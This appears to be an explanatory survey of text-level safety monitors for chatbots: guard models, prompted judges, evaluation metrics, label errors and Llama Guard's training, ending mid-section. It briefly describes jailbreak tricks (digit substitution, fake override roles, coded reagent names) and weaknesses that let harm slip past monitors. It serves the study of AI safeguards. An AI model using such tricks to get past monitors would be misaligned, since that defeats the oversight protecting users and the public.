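# Text-level safety classifiers and language-model judges for detecting harmful conversations

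## What do text-level safety monitors read, and what are they meant to flag?

A text-level safety monitor is a program that reads a conversation between a person and a language model and decides, from the text alone, whether to flag it as harmful or high-stakes. AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these monitors separately from the guarded model, which is the model that writes the chatbot's answers.

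Developers also train the guarded model itself to refuse harmful requests. People get around that training with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks on its own, and describes classifiers as a further layer that makes harmful help much harder to get from the deployed product.

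Developers build text-level monitors in two main ways. A finetuned classifier is a model trained further on labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe, or into categories of harm. Released versions are often called guard models. A prompted judge is a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, that gets no extra training and is given the conversation with an instruction to decide whether it is harmful. Both kinds need only text, so a company can use them to monitor a model it rents from someone else.

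An activation probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, whose input is the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Unlike a text-level monitor, it requires access to the model's internals. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared all three kinds of monitor on one task. Their probe performed about as well as mid-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation, because the guarded model produces its activations anyway.

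Text-level monitors grew out of online content moderation, where tools such as Jigsaw's Perspective API scored comments for toxicity. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, which covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta argued that existing tools suited chatbots badly because they did not distinguish what a user asks from what a model answers, each enforced one fixed policy, developers could not finetune them, and the underlying models were small. They instead released a finetuned language model with public weights. Finetuned guard models and prompted judges are now both in wide use, and the benchmark *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 such systems from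 17 developers. Some models share features of both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that OpenAI finetuned for safety work but that, like a judge, take the rules as part of their input.

### Where a monitor can act

Inan and colleagues illustrate their classifier with a short conversation in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. Suppose this exchange passes through a system with a monitor at every possible point.

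A monitor can first check the conversation at the prompt, before the guarded model has produced anything. It has only the user's question to read, and that question is harmless, so the conversation continues. If the user had asked how to steal a tiger, stopping here would have saved the most computation, because the model would not yet have generated an answer.

Monitors can also read the response while the model is still generating it, since chatbots commonly send an answer piece by piece. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use an exchange classifier that first assesses the prompt by itself, then evaluates the response in batches of tokens (words or fragments of words) as they appear, each time with the preceding conversation as context. In the tiger case, it could cut the answer off near the word "steal". The context matters more when a user and a model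 are speaking in code. Attackers have gotten models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and a response in those terms looks innocent without the prompt.

Developers who build on Claude can tell such an interruption from a refusal by Claude itself. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, an interrupted response has the stop reason "refusal" and a policy category such as cyber, whereas Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. After an interruption, the developer has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the history, because continuing the conversation unchanged will lead to more refusals.

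A monitor that waits for the finished response can read the whole exchange. For the tiger answer, Llama Guard's intended output is "unsafe" plus the code for criminal planning. The provider can hold the answer back until the monitor has classified it, which adds a delay, or deliver it and check in parallel. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) mentions evaluation both before and after delivery. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning monitor asynchronously so that users do not wait, and can still step in if the monitor finds something unsafe.

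Reviewing stored logs is slower still, but it can uncover patterns across messages. Three weeks of questions from one account about zoo locks, sedatives and animal transport are stronger evidence of intent than one joke about stealing a tiger, even if no single message reveals a plan. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarization, in which a system condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries to find account-level problems, such as automated influence operations, that are visible only across many interactions. OpenAI has a related safeguard, "safety context", which combines safety signals from several conversations. The drawback of reviewing logs is that the user already has the answers by the time a pattern emerges, so the provider can act only on what comes next.

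### Four different targets

Two monitors can read the same text and look for different things in it.

A **harmful request** is a prompt that seeks something the rules forbid, such as a text message that impersonates a bank to collect passwords. The request is still harmful if the model declines it. A **harmful response** is an answer that contains forbidden material, and it can follow a harmless question, as in the tiger conversation. Waibl and colleagues therefore test the two separately, using 1,400 prompts for harmful requests and 1,300 pairs of prompt and response for harmful responses.

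A **jailbreak attempt** is defined by how a request is presented. The user may replace letters with digits, tell the model to act as an emergency override system, or hide the real question in a list of ordinary ones. The question is usually harmful, but someone can also tell a chatbot to play an AI without rules and then ask it for a banana bread recipe. Whether a monitor should flag that depends on the monitor's purpose. Waibl and colleagues label a benign request in a jailbreak wrapper as benign because they are evaluating harmful intent. A provider that wants to know who is probing its defences could reasonably choose the opposite label, and a detector built for that provider would produce false positives on Waibl and colleagues' benchmark.

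McKenzie and colleagues define a **high-stakes interaction** as one whose context indicates that a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. For example, a parent might ask how much fever medicine a two-year-old can safely have four hours after a dose of cold remedy. A high-stakes monitor should flag this question because a wrong answer could injure the child, although a classifier for harmful content should let it through because the parent means no harm. Emotional intensity doesn't determine the stakes. In the study's training examples, an angry complaint about negligence at a construction site counts as high-stakes, while an equally heated quarrel about where to have dinner counts as low-stakes.

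Many requests are both harmful and high-stakes, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, but a request can also be only one of these. Many policies forbid writing an essay for a student to hand in as his own, although the stakes are very low. Medical questions can be high-stakes without being harmful, so a high detection rate on harmful content (the share of truly harmful items that a monitor flags) is weak evidence of how well the same monitor would do on them.

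### Policies and harm taxonomies

What counts as harmful comes from a policy, the written rules that say what is a violation. Most policies divide violations into a list of categories, called a harm taxonomy. BELLS-O uses eleven, along with a benign class for legitimate everyday requests:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Cyber | Malware, exploits, unauthorised access to systems |
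| Harm to minors | Endangering, exploiting or sexualising people under 18 |
| Harmful manipulation | Scams, phishing, psychological manipulation, misinformation |
| Hate speech | Discrimination against protected groups, or dehumanising them |
| Illegal activities | Trafficking, financial crime and other unlawful acts not listed elsewhere |
| Integrity and quality | Academic dishonesty, plagiarism, false credentials, spam |
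| Physical harm | Violence, weapons, instructions for injuring people |
| Privacy | Doxxing, surveillance, stalking, disclosure of personal data |
| Self-harm | Promotion of or instruction in suicide, self-injury or eating disorders |
| Sexual content | Explicit, pornographic or non-consensual intimate material |

Three of these (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation) correspond to systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Waibl and colleagues drew the rest from a review of earlier taxonomies, which vary widely. For example, Llama Guard's original six categories included guns and illegal weapons, which Perspective API had no category for.

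Besides naming categories, a policy must specify which content in each category to flag. Under Llama Guard's original guidelines, when a person expresses an intent to hurt themselves, even a supportive reply is a violation if it doesn't link to health resources. Markov and colleagues used subcategories to separate undesired content from acceptable content. Under their rules, medical and sex-education material is sexual content but not undesired, and quoting a hateful remark in order to comment on it is acceptable. "I will kill you" counts as violence, though Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the same sentence might be unobjectionable in fiction.

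A traditional classifier learns to separate content that breaks a policy from content that doesn't, using thousands of examples that people have labeled. The policy is never part of its input, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. A prompted judge receives the policy as text along with each conversation, and a developer can rewrite that text in an afternoon. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which no general taxonomy of harms would include.

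### What a flag triggers

The provider decides what happens after a monitor flags someone, and some of the possible consequences are much worse than others for a person flagged by mistake.

The mildest responses to a flag are invisible to the user. When a classifier at Anthropic detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, the system can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions to its system prompt (the standing directions that the model receives before the user's message). In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the answer entirely. Flags can also apply to users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra so that OpenAI can make its refusals more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. Other flags go to a second, more expensive monitor or to people. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes human review alongside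 classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Repeated or severe violations can lead to a warning or the loss of the account.

How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on what a flag triggers, and this matters because real harm is rare. Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, or 400 in a million. On a million such prompts, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% (the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags) would raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 25 for every real case, even if it caught all 400. If each flag blocks an answer, about 10,000 people lose a legitimate reply, but if it only sends the conversation to a second monitor, the provider pays for 10,000 more checks and those users may notice nothing.

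McKenzie and colleagues drew the same distinction from their results. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and their best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language-model monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user. They considered a false positive rate of 20 to 40% workable for a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers further analysis.

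Deployed systems show a similar spread in how much traffic they flag. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic in a trial run, which is low enough for flags to end in refusal. An earlier two-stage version passed about 10% of traffic from its first classifier to its second. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this second step to escalating a request to a manager. A two-stage system can tolerate false alarms from the first monitor because the second can correct them, but the second never receives the harmful conversations that the first let pass. For this reason, OpenAI wants the small classifiers at the front of its own system to have high recall (detection rate).

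Account bans are at the other extreme. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024. For the same period, it reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans, about 4% of the appeals. That percentage is a poor estimate of how often bans were mistaken, because the great majority of banned users never appealed and some of them may have been wrongly banned. A wrongly banned user loses access to the whole service until a reviewer reverses the decision.

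## How is a monitor's accuracy measured, and who decides the right answers?

Researchers test a monitor by running it on conversations that people or other models have already labelled harmful or harmless, and counting how often it matches the labels. The score depends on the monitor, how common harm is in the test set, and what the labellers counted as harmful. Either of the last two can change the score by more than the difference between competing monitors.

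### From scores to error rates

Most monitors produce a score rather than a plain yes or no. When a guard model answers "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a probability for each word, and researchers can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. The **threshold** is the score at which the monitor flags a conversation. Lowering it catches more harm but also causes more false alarms. Researchers choose different thresholds. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues used 0.5 for every guard model they compared. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba tested its own guard model at 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

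Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% at its chosen threshold. It reads a million conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (true positives, TP) | 100 (false negatives, FN) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 (false positives, FP) | 989,010 (true negatives, TN) | 999,000 |

The common measures are all ratios of these four counts. The last column of the next table shows the same monitor's results on a balanced test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, where it would raise only 10 false alarms.

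| Measure | Formula | On the million conversations | On the balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 99.0% | 94.5% |

**Precision** is the share of flags that are correct. At 8%, someone reviewing the flags would read about eleven harmless conversations for every harmful one. Catching all 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 900 would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%, because only 999 false alarms would remain alongside the 900 true flags.

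**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high. **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are right, and it is nearly useless when harm is rare. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the million conversations, which is higher than the accuracy of the monitor in the example.

### What published F1 scores leave out

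Guard-model papers usually rank systems by F1, on test sets where harm is far more common than in real traffic. The example monitor's F1 is 0.94 on the balanced set and 0.15 on the million conversations, although its behaviour is identical in both. The detection rate and the false positive rate don't change with the share of harmful items. A reader who has those two figures can work out the precision to expect on any traffic of the same kind:

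precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of conversations that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. If a paper gives only F1, this calculation is impossible.

Monitors with similarly high F1 scores can also differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. A monitor with 90% detection and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced set, close to the score of the monitor with 0.94. On the million conversations, it would raise 99,900 false alarms instead of 9,990.

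Comparing F1 scores across test sets is also risky, because F1 depends on the share of items that are harmful. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) reports this share for two common test sets. In the prompt test of Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, 233 of 359 items are harmful. In ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot, 362 of 2,853 are. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would have an F1 of about 0.92 on Aegis and 0.70 on ToxicChat. Flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.79 on Aegis and 0.23 on ToxicChat. ToxicChat therefore looks like a much harder test even when a monitor's error rates are the same on both.

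Some tables report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for finding harmful items with the F1 for finding harmless ones. The example monitor has an F1 of 0.15 on the million conversations but a macro-F1 of 0.57, because harmless conversations are easy to find when nearly all conversations are harmless.

Two monitors with similar accuracy or F1 can also make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public safety datasets into one test with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Two of the prompted judges, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 mini, had accuracies of 83% and 85%. Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%.

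Which of these is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Hu expresses this as a cost:

R = (1 − π) × false positive rate + πλ × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor fails to flag, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the example monitor on the million conversations, R is 0.00999 + 0.0001λ. Without a monitor, every harmful conversation is missed and R is 0.001λ. The monitor is therefore worth having only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If its false positive rate were 0.1%, a miss would have to be only slightly worse than a false alarm. A provider would surely consider a miss 11 times as bad as a false alarm when the conversation gives help with a nerve agent, but perhaps not when it produces an essay that a student means to hand in as his own.

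### Measures that vary the threshold

Precision, F1 and accuracy all describe a monitor at one threshold. AUROC describes how well its scores rank conversations, whatever the threshold:

AUROC = P(score of a random harmful item > score of a random harmless item)

To compute AUROC exactly for the million conversations, one would compare each of the 1,000 harmful scores with each of the 999,000 harmless ones and find the fraction of pairs in which the harmful score is higher, counting each tie as half. This fraction equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (hence the name), which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

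AUROC doesn't depend on how common harm is, which makes it easier to compare across test sets than F1. But it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and a provider that blocks answers cares only about low rates. Suppose that 5% of harmless conversations, perhaps crime fiction and security homework, score above every harmful one, and the other 95% score below every harmful one. The AUROC is high, at 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1% the monitor detects no harmful conversations, because everything it flags is harmless.

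The **detection rate at a fixed 1% false positive rate** avoids this problem. A tester finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of the harmless items (FP / (FP + TN) ≤ 0.01), then reports the share of harmful items flagged at that threshold, TP / (TP + FN). The example monitor detects 90% of harmful items by this measure. McKenzie and colleagues used it to compare their probes with language-model monitors.

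Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless test items. With 100 of them, one false alarm gives a measured rate of 1%. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless items could still have a true rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms, and most public test sets are smaller than that.

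Lek and colleagues report a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against detection rate as the threshold moves. Unlike AUROC, this area changes with the share of harmful items. On one set of chatbot responses, they found that the smallest ShieldGemma guard model had an area of 0.91 but an F1 of 0.26 at the standard threshold of 0.5. The model ranked harmful responses well and mostly needed a different threshold, but a developer who looked only at F1 would have discarded it.

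### Calibration

A provider may also want to use a monitor's score as a probability, for example to send everything between 20% and 80% to a human reviewer. This works only if the monitor is calibrated, so that about 70% of the conversations it scores at 0.7 are in fact harmful. The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

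Here pᵢ is the probability of harm that the monitor assigns to item i, and yᵢ is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and a monitor that assigned 0.5 to every item would score 0.25.

Calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to traffic where harm is rarer. On the balanced set, 99% of the conversations the example monitor flags are harmful, as are about 9% of those it leaves unflagged. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each flagged conversation and 0.09 to the rest, it is perfectly calibrated on that set, with a Brier score of 0.05. On the million conversations, only 8% of those it scores at 0.99 are harmful, so its probabilities are far too high. Yet its Brier score improves to 0.018, because most conversations are harmless and receive a score of 0.09, which is close to 0. A monitor that gave every conversation a probability of 0.001 would score even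 better, at 0.001, without distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones. A low Brier score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of such a constant guess.

Researchers often also report expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions by confidence and average the gap between each group's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that were right. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident by this measure. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides each model's raw scores (the log-odds of "flag") by one number fitted on held-out examples. It reduced the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions, since dividing by a positive number preserves the scores' order and sign. A well-calibrated model can still be poor at detecting harm. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration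 error of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items, the most of any.

### The public test sets

The same few public test sets appear in nearly every paper on guard models. Most of the sizes below come from *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised domains. The size of WildGuardTest comes from *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a guard model for the gaming platform Roblox.

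| Test set | Date | Size | Text | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 2022 | 1,680 | Single passages, treated as prompts | Eight categories from OpenAI's own policy |
| ToxicChat | 2023 | 2,853 | Messages from real users to an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna | People; toxicity and jailbreaking |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | 3,021 | Prompts paired with responses | People; 14 categories of harm |
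| WildGuardTest | 2024 | About 1,700 | Ordinary and adversarial prompts, with responses | Several people per item; harmful prompt, harmful response, refusal |
| Aegis 2.0 | 2025 | 1,964 prompts and 813 prompt-response pairs | NVIDIA's collection of prompts and exchanges | People; 12 core and 9 finer categories |

Of these, ToxicChat is the closest to a deployed chatbot's traffic, because its text comes from people using the chatbot Vicuna in 2023. But about 13% of its test messages are harmful, while Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of prompts to OpenAI. Vicuna was also a research demo, and people who use a chatbot for work or homework may write differently from people trying one out.

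XSTest, from 2023, was designed to catch chat models that refuse too much. It consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, along with truly unsafe prompts for contrast. A later version, XSTest-Response, adds model responses so that researchers can score moderators directly, as *AprielGuard* (2025) explains. XSTest is useful for finding monitors that react to alarming words, but its false positive rates will be higher than those a provider would see, because ordinary users rarely write harmless prompts that look dangerous.

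HarmBench, from 2024, is a collection of harmful requests that researchers use with automated attack methods to test whether a chat model complies. GuardBench, also from 2024, combines 40 existing safety datasets for testing guard models. Waibl and colleagues consider it the open benchmark most similar to their own, but note that it predates the current generation of guard models and judges and measures neither cost nor speed. Combining datasets gives broad coverage, but it also carries over any errors in their labels.

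### Why tests of refusal are poor tests of monitors

Researchers often run prompts from HarmBench or JailbreakBench through a monitor and report the share it flags. These benchmarks, however, measure whether a particular chat model refuses, not how accurate a monitor is.

Attack prompts such as those in HarmBench often come from a program that rewrites a prompt repeatedly until one specific model complies. Waibl and colleagues argue that a monitor's score on such prompts partly reflects which model the attacker targeted. For example, the prompt may contain a string of odd characters that worked on that model, and a monitor can learn to spot them without recognising the harm. Someone attacking another system would use different strings.

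Refusal tests and monitors also have different standards of success. If the chat model refuses a jailbreak attempt, a refusal test counts that as a good result for the model. A monitor should still flag the prompt, because the same user may succeed on the next attempt. For this reason, Waibl and colleagues left optimised attacks out of their jailbreak dataset and used patterns that don't depend on a target model.

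A test set that contains only attacks cannot measure false alarms, because it has no harmless items. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system of debating language-model judges, includes a test of 50 verified successful attacks. Several monitors get a perfect score on it, but a program that flagged everything would too.

Some prompts in refusal tests aren't harmful. *PolyGuard* (2025), a study of moderation in 17 languages, used two multilingual refusal tests, XSafety and MultiJail, which included a few innocuous prompts because they might lead a model to say something harmful. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o label the prompts again. Because the instructions affect the labels, they did this twice, once with the instructions of Llama Guard 3 and once with those of the first Aegis model, which produced two answer keys for the same prompts.

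### Disagreement among labellers

Human annotators often disagree about what is harmful, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes. First, annotators may misunderstand the task. Many datasets attach one label to a prompt and response together. If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the model refuses, an annotator judging only the response will call it safe, while another judging the whole exchange may not. Second, the policy may be vague. For example, it may ban "offensive language" without specifying whether a history lesson can quote some. Third, annotators may understand both the task and the policy but have different values.

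Test makers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which treats all three causes alike. That is reasonable when one annotator has misread the instructions, but it hides a minority view when the disagreement is about values. To separate the causes, Oesterling and colleagues built a simple model of each annotator. They listed which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appeared in each text, then fitted rules that use those concepts to predict when the annotator will say "unsafe". The rules predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy. On a dataset with human labels, the same method showed that demographic groups differed systematically in what they treated as unsafe.

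The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is how often two labellers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Three annotators who followed a detailed written policy to label responses to nine kinds of attack for *CourtGuard* reached a kappa of 0.786. If two people each call half the items unsafe, that kappa means they disagree on about one item in nine. A monitor can't be expected to match such labels much more often than the annotators match each other.

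### Labels written by language models

Hiring people to label tens of thousands of conversations is expensive, so test makers increasingly use language models instead. How well this works depends on the text and on how clearly the policy is written. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six public datasets, giving them each dataset's policy but not its labels. Their kappas with the existing labels were 0.89 and 0.87, which on balanced data means that each model disagreed with about 6% of the labels. The kappa between the two models was slightly higher, at 0.92. The difference could mean that some of the original labels are wrong or that the models share a bias, and 150 items are too few to tell which.

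On news comments, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports far lower agreement. Several language models rated comments from the Civil Comments dataset, each set to flag about 7.5% of them, the share that the human labels mark as toxic. Kappa with the human labels was between 0.22 and 0.33. The best model found 38% of the comments that people had marked as toxic, so most of its flags were on comments that people had not marked. News comments differ from chatbot conversations, and toxicity is a vaguer category than, for example, instructions for making a weapon. But ToxicChat and the OpenAI Moderation set also label toxicity or hate, so the same problem could affect model-written labels for them.

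### Policies that don't match

A monitor can follow its own policy perfectly and still score badly against labels written under another one. The guard model Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and a tester has to decide how to count "controversial". The results in *YuFeng-XGuard* include both choices for the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test set | F1 with the loose setting | F1 with the strict setting |
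|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| ToxicChat | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The model's knowledge of harm is the same in both columns. The strict setting suits Aegis partly because Aegis has a label for borderline cases, "needs caution", which testers may count as harmful. Most prompts in the Aegis test are also harmful, so extra false alarms lower F1 only slightly. They lower it more in ToxicChat, where harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by about seven to one. Changing the setting moves F1 by up to 17 points, while many published rankings are decided by differences of two or three points.

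A monitor's measured accuracy also depends on which types of harm its policy covers. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four, and Hu found that ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 types. Those misses count as errors for a developer who needs all 14, but not for one who needs only the four.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint of how much of the difference between guard models comes from this kind of mismatch. The researchers relabelled samples from nine datasets under one policy with 15 categories. Without further training, nine released guard models had accuracies from 45% to 77%. The researchers then trained eight models on the relabelled data, and the large differences nearly vanished, with all eight scoring between 87% and 89%. Part of that gain will have come from training on text from the same sources,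 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of policy.

### How many labels are wrong?

Several recent projects have rechecked the labels in public safety datasets. None gives a definitive error rate, because each compares the old labels with new judgments that may also be wrong.

The largest of these benchmarks, by Mo and colleagues, has 32,460 samples, including 9,219 from Aegis 2.0, 6,939 from the WildGuard data, 4,984 from ToxicChat, 4,425 from BeaverTails and 1,679 from OpenAI Moderation. They had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku relabel every sample. Human annotators decided the 12,327 samples (38%) on which the three models disagreed about the verdict or the exact categories. That figure overstates the disagreement about whether a sample is harmful, because it includes disputes about category alone, such as whether a threat is hate speech or violence. The models' agreement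 determined the final label for the other 62%, although Mo and colleagues describe the benchmark as human-annotated. No person adjudicated those samples, so any error the models share is still in the data.

Two guard-model developers report that a stronger model reversed many of the labels in the public data they had pooled for training. In *Protect* (2025), a "teacher" model disagreed with about 21% of the original labels, mostly by judging items safe that had been marked as violations. Alibaba found enough reversals between safe and unsafe in its own pool that it dropped about 10% of the data. Both developers were aligning data from many sources with their own standards, so a reversed label may reflect a different policy rather than a mistake.

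*CourtGuard* reports errors in the opposite direction, where human labellers had marked harmful items as safe. In one, a response recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. In another, a model agrees to write a fake news article meant to cause panic. The first is false medical advice that could hurt someone, and it should probably count as harmful under most policies. But the system's developers chose these examples from cases where it disagreed with the labels, and they don't report how often the labels were right.

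Even a small share of wrong labels matters at the low false positive rates that providers need. Suppose 2% of the items labelled harmless in a test set are really harmful. A perfect monitor would flag all of them, and its measured false positive rate would be 2%. Telling a monitor with a true rate of 1% from one with a true rate of 0.1% would require checking each measured false positive by hand. If the error rate in public test sets is anywhere near the 10% or 21% of labels that developers have disputed, the sets can be used to separate good monitors from bad ones, but not to show that any monitor is fit to block answers automatically.

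Some test makers leave out items whose labels are doubtful. Waibl and colleagues kept only prompts that were clearly harmful or clearly benign. Hu dropped everything rated 3 from ToxiGen, a dataset in which people rated statements about social groups from 1 to 5 for toxicity. This makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier. A deployed monitor has to judge borderline cases too, so its error rates will probably be higher than those measured on the cleaned set.

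### Training data that overlaps with tests

A monitor can also score well because its training data included the test items. Developers train guard models on the same public datasets that they and others use for testing, and copies of the same prompts appear across those datasets under different names.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports overlap between its training data and public test sets on which it was scored. Its developers had removed overlaps between their 464,092 training examples and four internal test sets, and they checked the public sets after training. About 21% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts overlapped with the training data, including 176 substantive prompts that matched word for word. For ToxicChat the figure was 3.2%. The amount of overlap found depends on what counts as a match. An earlier rule, based on runs of four characters, would have discarded 92 to 96% of the candidate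 training data, and the developers replaced it with one based on runs of three words.

Contamination can greatly inflate scores, though its effect is hard to separate from other causes. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts it hadn't seen. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation. But the JailbreakBench prompts ask plainly for harmful things, and a detector built to recognise manipulative instructions might miss them even if it had memorised nothing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests contamination as the cause, but the new prompts may also be harder.

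A milder form of the problem arises when a developer trains on one part of a dataset and tests on another. The two parts share no items, but their style, topics and labelling policy are the same. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained their classifier on WildGuard's training data and included WildGuardTest among their nine tests, which is common practice. Mo and colleagues measured the difference by holding out two whole sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Four retrained guard models had an F1 of 0.90 to 0.91 on familiar sources, but 0.37 to 0.66 on the held-out ones. Some of that drop occurs because harm is rare in ToxicChat, which lowers F1, but accuracy also fell, from 88–89% to 81–85%.

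To compare guard models fairly, a tester can report results separately for datasets that a model has trained on, as Hu does for WildGuard and Aegis. This requires knowing what each model trained on, but Lek and colleagues note that guard models often learn from large proprietary collections, which outsiders cannot check.

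## How is a language model finetuned into a safety classifier?

A developer builds a finetuned classifier by training a pretrained language model further on labelled conversations. The developer chooses a base model, defines a taxonomy, collects and labels prompts and responses, formats them together with the policy, trains the model, and sets a threshold. Meta followed these six steps to build Llama Guard in 2023, and most later guard models change only one or two of them.

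### How Meta built Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues started from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion ("7B") parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They chose it over the two larger sizes partly because it costs less to run. These costs add up quickly for a monitor, which has to read every conversation, including the great majority that are harmless.

The prompts are the opening messages of conversations in a harmlessness dataset published by Anthropic. Internal versions of Llama wrote new answers to them, some cooperative and some refusing. Members of Meta's red team, who usually attack the company's own models, then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of which were used for training. The categories were very uneven in size. Criminal planning had 3,915 prompts, illegal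 weapons had 166 and self-harm had 89, so the model was trained on roughly 67 self-harm prompts.

Each training example contains an instruction to check either the user's messages or the model's, the policy as a numbered list of categories, the conversation, and a description of the required output. The output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed on the next line by the codes of the violated categories.

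A model that always trained on the same six categories could memorise them and ignore the policy it is given. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues varied the policy between examples. In some examples, they removed categories the conversation didn't violate. In others, they removed every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe", so a request for help with a burglary would be labelled safe if the policy didn't mention crime. They also shuffled the category numbers. Because of this training, Llama Guard can follow a modified policy to some extent, although Meta finetuned it on versions of only one policy.

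Llama Guard's instructions for classifying prompts and responses differ by only a few words. Later tests suggest that guard models often fail to judge the response separately from the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 harmless responses with a harmless prompt and then a harmful one, and had guard models classify only the response. The verdict should be the same both times. The harmful prompt raised the share of responses flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. A monitor with this fault can flag an appropriate refusal because of the prompt it answers. Verdicts hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and responses. ShieldGemma's result may overstate how well it makes this distinction, though, because some versions flag very little at the standard threshold.

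### What training minimises

During training, the model predicts a probability that each example is harmful, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

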